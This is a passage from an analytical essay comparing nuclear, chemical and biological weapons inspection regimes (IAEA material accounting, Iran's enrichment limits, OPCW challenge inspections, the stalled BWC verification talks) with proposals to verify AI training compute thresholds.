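President Eisenhower proposed a different bargain in his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations in December 1953. Countries would get help with civilian nuclear technology, and an international agency would monitor the nuclear material. The IAEA, founded in 1957, has both promoted nuclear energy and inspected it ever since.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, made the bargain law. In Article III, states without nuclear weapons agree to IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Exporters may send them nuclear material and specialised equipment only if safeguards apply. In Article IV, the parties affirm an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and promise to help one another do so. The article doesn't mention enrichment or reprocessing, the two processes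 that can produce material for a bomb, and governments have long argued about whether the right includes them. Miller thinks the right can include them, and notes that this lets a state seeking weapons use the treaty as cover.

So nations ended up with roughly the arrangement that Barnard and colleagues had considered hopeless, and it has worked better than they expected. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the checks on nonproliferation, on American and Soviet arsenals, and on nuclear tests. He found no known major failure by the strongest system of each type. An earlier nonproliferation system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, although all the weapons programmes involved came to light or ended before producing a weapon. The stronger systems' record is encouraging, but Baker knows of only a few serious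 attempts to cheat them, so they have had few chances to fail.

The bargain is also unequal. The IAEA inspects the five recognised nuclear-weapon states under voluntary offers, and its 2024 conclusions for them covered only selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

Inspection probably helped the civilian industry grow, because exporters could reassure anyone who worried about where their reactors would end up. But the industry also influenced inspection. In a 1957 document that Miller quotes, the US National Security Council argued that American pre-eminence in peaceful nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards. Because trade and inspection grew together, it is hard to say how many reactors governments would have built without inspectors.

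### How inspectors count plutonium

IAEA inspectors work somewhat like warehouse auditors. The state first sends them the plant's design, which they use to divide the plant into zones and choose where to measure what enters or leaves. The operator records every movement of material and periodically measures everything on hand. Inspectors then compare the records, count items, weigh containers and analyse samples. Cameras and seals help them tell whether anyone has moved material between visits.

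From these measurements the IAEA calculates the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

A hypothetical reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium. It takes in 8,000 kg and ships out 7,900 kg, so 600 kg should remain. The closing measurement is 560 kg, which leaves 40 kg unaccounted for.

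At a power reactor, fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count, so any missing item would call for an investigation. At a reprocessing plant, the plutonium is in liquids and powders, and some of it sticks to the pipes. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent when it balances the accounts of such a plant. If the plant has processed about 8,000 kg of plutonium, that is a standard deviation of about 80 kg, so a shortfall of 40 kg is unremarkable. If inspectors accept a false alarm 5 per cent of the time and want to catch a real loss 95 per cent of the time, the smallest loss they can detect is about 3.3 standard deviations, or roughly 260 kg.

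That is far above the IAEA's yardstick, the "significant quantity", which is the approximate amount from which the agency can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, if the uranium is highly enriched, and 75 kg if it isn't. In the example, annual accounts could miss more than thirty significant quantities. Monthly accounts would reduce the smallest detectable loss to about 22 kg, which is still nearly three. Inspectors have to cover the remaining gap with cameras, seals and other monitoring.

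Critics think that even 8 kg is too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and in the 1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, argued for a figure of about 1 kg. One reply is that the IAEA's number is meant for a state making its first bomb, which would waste some of the material. A lower number also wouldn't make measurements more precise, so adopting one would mostly be an admission that accounting alone can't protect a large plant.

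Timing is a separate difficulty. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, pure plutonium compounds in 1 to 3 weeks, and plutonium in used fuel in 1 to 3 months. Low-enriched uranium would take 3 to 12 months. These estimates assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. IAEA guidance quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* ties the time allowed for detection to these estimates, but permits more time in states where the agency has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. If a state has a stock of separated plutonium, inspectors could do everything right and still give other governments only a few days' warning.

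None of this detects an undeclared plant. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed, and it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the programme. American analysts had been looking for the wrong thing. In a 1983 CIA report quoted by Miller, they judged that Iraq could have a weapon by the 1990s only if a foreign supplier provided a large reactor, preferably a power reactor. According to Baker, Iraq's near-success drove governments to strengthen the system. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol, which requires states to declare more and gives inspectors wider access.

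### Whether civilian programmes spread weapons

If inspection makes it acceptable to sell nuclear technology, it matters whether that technology leads to weapons. Fuhrmann (2009) argues in *Spreading Temptation* that it does. In a statistical analysis, he found that civilian nuclear cooperation made states more likely to pursue weapons and eventually to acquire them, even when the help seemed harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. He proposes that trained people and working equipment reduce the expected cost of a bomb, so a government is more easily tempted to start a weapons program. He concludes that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

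Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reached a similar result in 2014 for aid from the IAEA, which also carries out the inspections. According to Miller's summary, states that received the agency's technical assistance on the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. This is uncomfortable for defenders of the safeguards bargain, because the agency offered such help as part of it.

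*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) contains replies to Fuhrmann, published in the same journal, and his response. Much of the wider disagreement is about which kind of help matters. In a book that year, Kroenig linked the spread of weapons to "sensitive" assistance, such as help with enrichment or reprocessing. If he is right, a supplier could sell power reactors fairly safely while refusing to sell enrichment plants.

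Miller tested directly whether power programmes lead states to pursue weapons. He counted a state as having a power programme if it had a power reactor in operation or under construction, and as pursuing weapons if it had taken an important step such as a cabinet-level decision. Twenty-eight states had power programmes between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued weapons. Seventeen states pursued weapons between 1954 and 2009. Ten of those had a power programme at some point during the pursuit, but only five had one before the pursuit began: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of these, only Argentina already had a power reactor running, and scholars disagree about whether it ever wanted a bomb.

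He then compared states year by year from 1954 to 2000. States with power programmes were not significantly more likely to start a weapons programme, and among states that had started one, those with power programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed. But with only 17 cases of pursuit, he could easily have missed a moderate effect, so his results are better evidence against a strong link than against any link at all.

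Miller accepts that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier, but argues that it also brings political restraints that offset this. Reactors, foreign contracts and known scientists give intelligence agencies something to watch. In the 1970s the United States fully or partly blocked proposed sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or obtained stronger safeguards on them. Sanctions would also do more harm to a state with a power programme, because most countries import their fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those belonged to a suppliers' group that requires safeguards. A state that wants to avoid attention may therefore do better to seek a bomb without a power industry, as Israel, North Korea and Syria did.

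This complicates the preservation claim. If Miller is right, the surviving industry helps restrain governments by giving them something to lose. A government that dismantled its reactors would lose some technical capacity, but other states would also lose a means of putting pressure on it.

### How selection could produce the correlation

States don't receive nuclear help at random. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) analyzes more than 2,000 bilateral nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Suppliers mostly chose partners for strategic reasons, such as having enemies in common, and concern about proliferation explained very little. States with dangerous enemies are also the most likely to want a bomb.

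A hypothetical example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose 20 of 100 states face a serious threat, and 40 per cent of those seek weapons whether or not anyone helps them, while none of the other 80 do. Suppliers help 15 of the threatened states and 25 of the safe ones.

| | Threatened states | Safe states | States seeking weapons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Received help** | 15 | 25 | 6 of 40 | 15% |
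| **Received none** | 5 | 55 | 2 of 60 | 3.3% |

States that received help appear four and a half times as likely to seek weapons, even though the help made no difference. Causation could also run in the other direction, if a government that has already decided to build a bomb asks for a research reactor as a first step.

Researchers can adjust for recorded threats, such as military disputes, but not for secret decisions. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann examined cases that his theory explained badly and tested whether suppliers favoured oil producers or whether new suppliers behaved differently. He found no significant support for either idea, but these tests provide little evidence about what the recipients intended. Selection can also hide a real effect. If suppliers refuse the states they suspect most, the states that receive help will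 look safer than an average state would be with the same technology.

Fuhrmann and Miller may both be partly right. An agreement to train physicists gives a country skills without much scrutiny, whereas a power station brings scrutiny and dependence on imports. Neither study measures the effect of inspection itself, because neither can compare the same civilian programme with and without inspectors.

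### Iran's centrifuges

Iran is the case where governments argued most openly about how much capacity an inspected state should keep. Construction of a power reactor at Bushehr began in 1975 and stopped during the war with Iraq, when the weapons programme began. In 2002 an opposition group exposed secret nuclear work. IAEA inspectors then found violations, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, and years of negotiation led to the 2015 deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

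The deal allowed Iran to keep enriching uranium under close inspection. Iran agreed to reduce its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100, of which only 5,060 were allowed to enrich. It could not enrich above 3.67 per cent, which is enough for power-station fuel, or keep more than 300 kg of the enriched uranium gas. American officials estimated that Iran's breakout time, the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb, rose from two or three months to about a year.

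A rough calculation shows where those figures come from. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. The table gives the work that goes into each kilogram of uranium-235, calculated with the standard formula and assuming the leftover uranium is 0.3 per cent uranium-235.

| Enrichment | Typical use | Work per kg of uranium-235 | Share of the work to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
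| 3.67% | Power-station fuel | 127 units | 59% |
| 60% | Very little civilian use | 209 units | 97% |
| 90% | Weapons | 214 units | 100% |

Producing one significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units of enrichment work. These estimates assume that each of Iran's basic centrifuges does 0.9 units a year. Before the deal, Iran had roughly 10,000 of them running and enough low-enriched uranium to leave only the last 41 per cent of the work, about 2,200 units, which would have taken three months. Under the deal, 5,060 centrifuges could do about 4,550 units a year, and the permitted stock of low-enriched uranium would have saved Iran only about 950 of the 5,400 units. The rest would have taken nearly a year.

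The calculation also shows why critics objected to any enrichment. Making ordinary reactor fuel already takes more than half the enrichment work needed for a bomb. The deal left Iran with far fewer working centrifuges than it would have had with no deal, but compared with a ban on enrichment, it left Iran with thousands of them and people who knew how to run them.

Later events give some evidence on the second comparison. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, objecting among other things that it didn't restrict Iran enough or cover Iran's missiles. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran at first kept complying, as IAEA reports confirmed, and reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified. In 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kg at that level, more than ten significant quantities. Even the 5,060 centrifuges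 that the deal allowed could have enriched one significant quantity of it to weapons grade in under two weeks.

That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites, destroying equipment. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and UN sanctions returned in September. In November 2025 the agency reported that it still could not verify what had happened to the stock, which was the most dangerous material. Dismantling the plants by agreement might have gone better, since inspectors could have stayed to watch.

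Iran's record supports the critics' claim that an inspected programme can keep skills and machines ready for later use, but it gives little support to the idea that inspection created them. Iran did its early work in secret, and its enriched uranium stock became most dangerous after the agreed limits broke down.

### Where compute differs from uranium

Nuclear accounting works because matter is conserved. Apart from known losses and gains inside reactors, uranium that entered a plant is still there, has left, or was measured wrongly. Computation is a flow, so once a chip has finished a calculation, no stock of past operations remains for an inspector to measure. An idle hour can look the same afterwards as an hour of secret work.

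An inspector who compares declared jobs with a cluster's capacity is trying to balance a similar equation, and small errors would matter as much as they do in the plutonium plant. If 100,000 accelerators each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for a year, they perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in total. An error of 1 per cent is then about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, enough to hide a training run above the EU's threshold.

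Chips are a better match for nuclear material. An inspector can count them, much as inspectors count fuel assemblies, and check that none are missing. The count shows how much a party could train, but not what it did train. Baker's rough calculations suggest that the direct cost of inspecting AI chips in data centres would be similar to, or lower than, what states accepted for nonproliferation. He adds that this depends on further research into secure and affordable ways to check what the hardware does.

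A second difference is that a thief can copy a trained model's weights and leave the original in place, whereas stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the plant 8 kg short. If the copy reaches another country, inspecting or even closing the cluster that trained the model will not bring it back. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but usually far fewer than it took to train it.

Uranium also carries a physical marker of its likely use, whereas a computing cluster leaves no comparable trace. Inspectors who find particles of 60 per cent enriched uranium at a plant licensed for 3.67 per cent can recognise the discrepancy without knowing the operator's intentions.

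The nuclear industry is "niche," in Vaynman and Volpe's term, and its small number of fuel suppliers gives other states some leverage. The supply of advanced chips is similarly concentrated, but their users are not. Leverage over chips also ends sooner, because a chip keeps working after the supplier stops selling, whereas a reactor needs new fuel every year or two.

### How compute thresholds erode

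The significant quantity for plutonium can stay the same for decades because the physics of a bomb doesn't change, even if designers improve. Compute thresholds are less stable, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the speed of this change from more than 200 evaluations of models published between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The table applies three years of such progress to a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today. The last column assumes 100 accelerators at the same speed as before.

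| Annual fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after three years | Time on 100 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 7.9 years |
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 1.7 × 10^24 | 16 months |
| 2.8-fold (halving every 8 months) | 4.4 × 10^23 | 128 days |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 | 107 days |
| 5.3-fold (halving every 5 months) | 6.8 × 10^22 | 20 days |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^22 | 13 days |

Over three years, the requirement falls by a factor of 27 if it drops threefold each year and by a factor of 216, eight times as much, if it drops sixfold. Faster chips would shorten the times further.

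There is good reason to doubt that one rate applies everywhere. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not whether they can help with a cyberattack. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the historical gain came from changes that help large models more than small ones, including the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If so, small developers can't count on the full average improvement, and capabilities may spread below a threshold more slowly than the table implies. But small developers can also train on a stronger model's outputs, which gives them some of its abilities without the full cost of developing them.

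Letting a finished model compute for longer weakens a threshold further. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2023 that developers could often reduce the training compute they need about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute each time the model runs. A tenfold reduction would lower the requirement in the threefold row from 3.7 × 10^23 to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The extra cost of running the model would discourage a company that serves millions of customers, but it might not deter a government that wanted to answer one difficult question. Inspectors who measured only training would miss the additional compute used to run the model.

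A fixed threshold also limits permitted developers less over time. After three years at the threefold rate, a company that stays just below 10^25 FLOP could train a model that would have taken nearly 2.7 × 10^26 at the start. Baker suggests updating thresholds to keep covering high-risk development, but each reduction adds more organisations with smaller clusters. At 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would have to watch anyone who could use a hundred accelerators for two weeks, including many universities and ordinary companies. The number of inspectors might become as hard to accept as the 300 that the consultants of 1946 expected at a single plant.

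## Chemical and biological inspection

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on a few materials that most factories never use, but many ingredients of chemical weapons also go into plastics, dyes and medicines, and the microbes in biological weapons have peaceful uses too. Governments responded with two very different treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sends inspectors into ordinary factories, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors at all.

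### How the chemical treaty separates weapons from industry

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks whether the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention comply with it. Article II, as reproduced in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *CWC*, counts every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack.

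The types and quantities must also be "consistent with such purposes", so inspectors can check more than intentions. If a dye factory needs 50 tonnes of an ingredient a year and buys 500, its owner has to explain the other 450. Specialists call this rule the general-purpose criterion. It covers chemicals invented after diplomats wrote it, as well as common ones. Chlorine purifies drinking water, but it counted as a chemical weapon when Syrian aircraft dropped it on towns during the civil war, as OPCW investigators concluded they had.

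Inspectors can't follow every chemical in the economy, so the treaty also has three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals that states developed or used mainly as weapons and that have little or no peaceful use, according to WFUNA's *OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for a student simulation of the organisation. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry makes only in modest amounts. Schedule 3 chemicals are also potential weapons or ingredients, but industry makes them in bulk. The schedules determine what companies must declare and how closely inspectors watch them, not what is illegal, so a chemical on no list can still be a weapon.

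For routine inspections, governments collect declarations from their companies and pass them to the OPCW, whose inspectors visit a selection of the plants. The inspectors compare each declaration with the plant's equipment and records, and check that the plant isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals. In the years before the COVID-19 pandemic, they carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year, with several thousand plants eligible. Chemical companies helped work out the procedures, and they had a commercial reason to support the treaty because it restricts trade in some of the listed chemicals with countries that haven't joined.

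Members also had to destroy the weapons they already owned. *Information About the Convention*, from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), gives the original deadline as ten years, with one possible extension. The United States took 26 years, destroying the last munition in its declared stockpile on 7 July 2023 at the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky. The OPCW (2023) confirmed that no other member had any declared weapons left. Its inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 metric tonnes since 1997, a figure that excludes anything a member failed to declare. Wasil and colleagues recount that Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

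Any member that suspects cheating can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory. The accused state may get only 12 hours' notice and can't refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state can still protect its secrets through what the treaty calls managed access, which lets it cover equipment, log off computers and restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain listed chemicals. In Coe and Vaynman's model, agreement is easiest when inspectors learn only whether the other side is complying, and the restriction on sample analysis comes close to that condition.

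The right to request a challenge inspection is the strongest inspection right in any global arms treaty, but no government has ever used it, although it may have deterred some cheating. Accusers risk embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and they may have to reveal how they learned of the site. Powerful allies can also protect an accused state. The OPCW sent fact-finding missions to Syria and suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected it in the UN Security Council. In 2024 the United States accused Russia itself of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. According to Wasil and colleagues, the OPCW considered the evidence "insufficiently substantiated" and opened no official inspection.

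### The nerve agents that states may keep

The chemical treaty lets members make or keep Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous category, for research, medicine and protection, for instance to test gas masks. The treaty's verification annex caps each state's total, usually given as one tonne. Most of the production must happen at one small plant, which the state declares and the OPCW inspects. The annex also limits the size of the plant's equipment, which makes it harder to switch to bulk production.

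Some laboratories must also be able to recognise these chemicals. WFUNA describes a network of designated laboratories that analyse environmental and medical samples for the OPCW and must keep passing proficiency tests to stay designated. Chemists generally confirm an identification by comparing the sample with a known specimen or with recorded measurements of one, so somebody must already have made the chemical, though perhaps only a tiny amount.

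This knowledge can be both useful and awkward, as a case in the English city of Salisbury shows. In March 2018, an attacker there poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, with a nerve agent. Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down, a few miles away, identified the chemical, and the British government blamed Russia. Russian officials then suggested that Porton Down could have been the source. The OPCW sent samples to designated laboratories, which confirmed the British identification, so other governments didn't have to rely on Porton Down's analysis. The laboratories did not establish who had made the nerve agent.

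Whether the permitted stocks amount to entrenchment depends on what they are compared with. Compared with having no treaty, they amount to containment. Even if all 193 members held a full tonne, the total would be less than 0.3 per cent of what the OPCW has watched them destroy, and most members declare no Schedule 1 plant at all. A ban without exceptions would leave less capacity, and what remained might not last as long, because the present rules give defence ministries a lawful reason to keep trained chemists and working equipment indefinitely. But under such a ban, honest governments couldn't test their masks properly and might struggle to prove that an attack had taken place, while a government that cheated would keep its skills.

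The cap works because an army needs tonnes of a chemical weapon, while a laboratory needs only grams. The cap does much less to stop assassins, who also need very little.

The treatment of old weapons factories looks more like preservation. NACWC notes that members could ask to convert them to peaceful use instead of demolishing them. Members declared 97 production facilities, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* lists repurposing existing chemical plants as one way the weapons could return. Still, the 23 converted sites add very little to the thousands of ordinary chemical plants that nobody proposed to close.

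### Why the biological treaty has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention also defines what it bans by purpose, but it relies almost entirely on what governments choose to report. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes three layers of compliance measures, one legally binding, one politically binding and one wholly voluntary, and calls verification the "elusive" fourth. Since 1987 members have agreed to submit annual reports on their laboratories, biodefence programmes and disease outbreaks. The office that handles the reports opened in 2006 with three staff.

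The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. According to Wasil and colleagues, Biopreparat ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. Western governments learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. This is strong evidence against the idea that a dangerous capacity declines without inspections to legitimise it. It is weaker evidence that inspectors would have stopped the programme, since Soviet leaders might have refused to let them in.

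Biology is also hard to inspect. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* notes that governments can't ban dangerous microbes altogether, because researchers need them for vaccines and treatments. A government that cheats can also quickly destroy its cultures before inspectors arrive. The article cites Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological threats and concludes that nobody can verify this treaty as accurately and reliably as nuclear treaties. A cap like the one on Schedule 1 chemicals would achieve little, because a government could legally keep a few vials of microbes and grow more whenever it wanted.

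Inspectors can sometimes detect a large programme anyway. In 1995 UN inspectors showed that Iraq had imported far more nutrients for growing bacteria than its hospitals needed. Iraq then admitted producing biological weapons agents, and admitted more after a senior official defected that August. The inspectors had in effect applied the test of consistent quantities, and they didn't need to find a prohibited sample to do so.

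The biological treaty's members tried to fill the gap in the 1990s. In 1991 they asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study possible verification measures. The experts examined 21 measures and reported in 1993 that no single one would be enough, but combinations could strengthen the treaty. In 1994 the members created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate on this basis, and by 2001 it had a draft protocol with declarations, visits and investigations. Dando and Whitby (2025) still expect a more effective treaty to need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons.

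The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. The chief US negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities" and that the protocol would put national security and companies' confidential information at risk. More visits might have addressed the first objection by catching more cheats, but they would have worsened the second by exposing more American biodefence work and more of the drug industry's secrets. American drug companies were already lobbying against the visits in the draft.

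In a separate dispute over exports, Iran and several other developing countries wanted to limit richer countries' controls on biological equipment, while the United States feared that the protocol would weaken those controls. Other governments also had reservations about the draft, so the American decision may have hidden disagreements that would otherwise have surfaced.

### Whether defence requires the prohibited skill

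Before the protocol failed, the United States, Britain and Russia had tried inspecting one another. In September 1992 they agreed to exchange visits and clear up suspicions about the old Soviet programme. Their joint statement, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), also set up expert groups, whose tasks included looking for equipment or "excess capacity inconsistent with their stated purpose" and promoting the conversion of former weapons facilities. A minister later told the UK Parliament that British and American officials had visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994, and that Russian officials had made visits in return.

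The visitors had enough skill to recognise a weapons programme, but they could not make Russia explain it. *Biological Weapons Convention* quotes David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part, calling the exercise "a significant achievement" because it produced evidence that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty from 1975 to 1991. He also said it "failed dramatically" because Russia never fully accounted for what it had done.

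Kelly had learned much of that skill at Porton Down, which by then did only defensive work, so he could recognise a weapons programme without having worked in one. American officials brought in William Patrick, a veteran of the offensive programme that the United States had ended in 1969, to question Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected in 1992. Patrick could probably follow Alibek's account in more detail than someone who had never made such weapons. These cases suggest that experience of the prohibited work is useful to an inspector but not essential, and that a state doesn't have to keep producing weapons to preserve that experience.

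Visits can also weaken a rival's reason for keeping a programme. Alibek toured American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991. By his own account, he had believed until then that the United States still had a weapons programme, and he came home convinced that it didn't.

Defensive work can come close to what the treaty prohibits. In September 2001, weeks after Washington rejected the protocol, *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. They had also assembled a small production plant from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The officials responsible said the projects were defensive and used only harmless substitutes for the real agents. Some arms control experts replied that the treaty bans such a bomb whatever the reason for building it.

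Keeping those projects secret, whatever their merits, made innocent research harder to defend. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running prohibited research in Ukrainian laboratories. Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022) reports that the treaty's members met in September and reached no consensus. Russia then asked the UN Security Council to investigate. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (2022) reports that the Council rejected the request, and that experts familiar with peaceful research saw nothing in the published material inconsistent with such research. But the treaty has no standing inspectorate that could have visited the laboratories and reported its findings.

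An AI institute would raise the same suspicion if it trained a dangerous model to find out what inspectors should look for. Its defence would be more convincing if it had declared the experiment beforehand and let outsiders watch.

### The current biological talks

In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) agreed to discuss verification again and set up a working group. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which delegates have since revised, proposes another working group rather than an inspectorate. The new group would develop verification measures and report to the treaty's Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032. It would consider on-site and off-site methods, mandatory declarations and a new agency. The draft adds that any measures should not harm members' national security or intellectual property, two of the concerns that contributed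 to the protocol's failure in 2001.

Some of the proposals would deliberately spread biological skill. The draft calls for verification expertise in every region, so that experts would be available when needed. It also recommends an international laboratory network to exchange equipment, materials and training for peaceful work. Even if this counts as entrenchment, inspection isn't the cause. According to *BWC Article X* (2025), a preprint on the treaty's cooperation clause, members already have a duty to make peaceful biology as widely accessible as possible. The duty dates from 1972, when members agreed to the treaty without inspections.

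President Trump seemed to improve the prospects for verification in September 2025, when he told the United Nations that the United States would pioneer an AI system to verify the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged other members to use the political opening instead of analysing the details. Few details were available, because neither the White House nor the State Department had published a plan, as The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* points out. When delegates met in Geneva in August 2026, the United States questioned the term "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, Richard Guthrie reported in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Most of the objections in earlier sessions had come from Iran and Russia.

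By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft, including nearly all of the list of topics for future verification talks. But agreement on each paragraph is provisional until members accept the whole document, which any one of them can block. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) quotes Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, as warning that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The working group has only five days of meetings left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Even if it succeeds, governments will only have agreed to start new negotiations on verification, 25 years after the last ones ended.

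### Which regime compute resembles

A treaty on AI training could borrow from both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention. The chemical convention is the better guide to finding the facilities, while the biological convention is more useful for judging what goes on inside them.

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI training | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
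| **Evidence** | A sample can reveal a banned substance | The same microbe may have a peaceful use | The same chips run permitted and prohibited jobs | Biology |
| **Facilities** | Military stocks require sizeable plants | A small laboratory may be enough | Large clusters use a lot of power | Chemistry |
| **Quantity** | A cap on stocks limits the harm | Microbes multiply | A cap limits training, but anyone with a finished model can copy it | Chemistry before training ends, biology afterwards |
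| **Removing evidence** | Traces can last for years | A cheat can destroy cultures quickly | A cheat can delete models and logs quickly | Biology |
| **Pace of change** | Slow | Fast | Very fast | Biology |
| **Commercial secrets** | Chemical companies accepted inspection | Drug companies resisted it | Companies guard their model weights and code | Biology |

The most serious difference is in the evidence. A nerve agent in a fertiliser plant, or highly enriched uranium in a plant that makes power-station fuel, is suspicious in itself, but 50,000 busy accelerators are not. Managed access would also need different rules, because the chemical treaty lets the inspected state log off its computers. That does little harm when the evidence is in a pipe or a storage tank, but in a data centre the computers hold most of the evidence.

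The general-purpose criterion is harder to apply to AI training than to chemicals. A court or an inspector can judge whether 500 tonnes of an ingredient is consistent with making dye, because dye factories have roughly predictable needs. A similar test might work for a narrow AI system. If a company said that a model for reading chest X-rays needed 10^26 FLOP, an inspector would have good reason to doubt it. But a company training a general assistant can truthfully say that more compute makes the assistant better, so almost any amount is consistent with its declared purpose. The inspector would then have to test the finished model, and by that time the prohibited capability might already exist.

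A frontier training cluster is easier to find than a biological laboratory, and probably easier than many chemical plants. This advantage will shrink as algorithms improve. If a dangerous model can eventually be trained on a few racks in an ordinary office building, inspectors will face something like the problem of finding biological laboratories. The comparison with chemistry is therefore strongest for the newest and largest models.

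Compute thresholds also have much in common with the chemical schedules, since both direct inspectors' attention to part of a very large industry. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe in their survey that the chemical treaty's 1997 inspection rules still largely work because the weapons haven't fundamentally changed. The schedules were slow to reflect the changes that did occur. Members first added to them after the Salisbury attack, and the additions took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. At the rate Anson Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about tenfold in that time.

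The delay did little legal damage, because the general-purpose criterion already banned the Salisbury nerve agent. A compute agreement that consisted only of a threshold would lack such a ban, so a developer could train a dangerous model just below the limit and break no rule until governments agreed on a lower one. Negotiators could add a general ban on training models for certain harmful purposes and use the threshold only to decide whom to inspect. They could also let a technical body revise the threshold without reopening the treaty, although governments might not trust it with that power. The biological talks have had a similar difficulty with their proposed science advice mechanism, which borrows from the chemical treaty's Scientific Advisory Board. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) records delegates debating what "consensus" should mean in the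 mechanism's reports.

An AI inspectorate would also have to keep its inspectors' knowledge up to date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, whereas senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years, and already loses experienced people as a result. The limit does less harm in chemistry than it would in AI, because a departing chemical inspector's knowledge stays useful for a long time. An AI inspectorate would have to replace departing experts and retrain those who stayed, while the companies under inspection tried to hire both.

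## Whether the inspector needs the capacity being inspected

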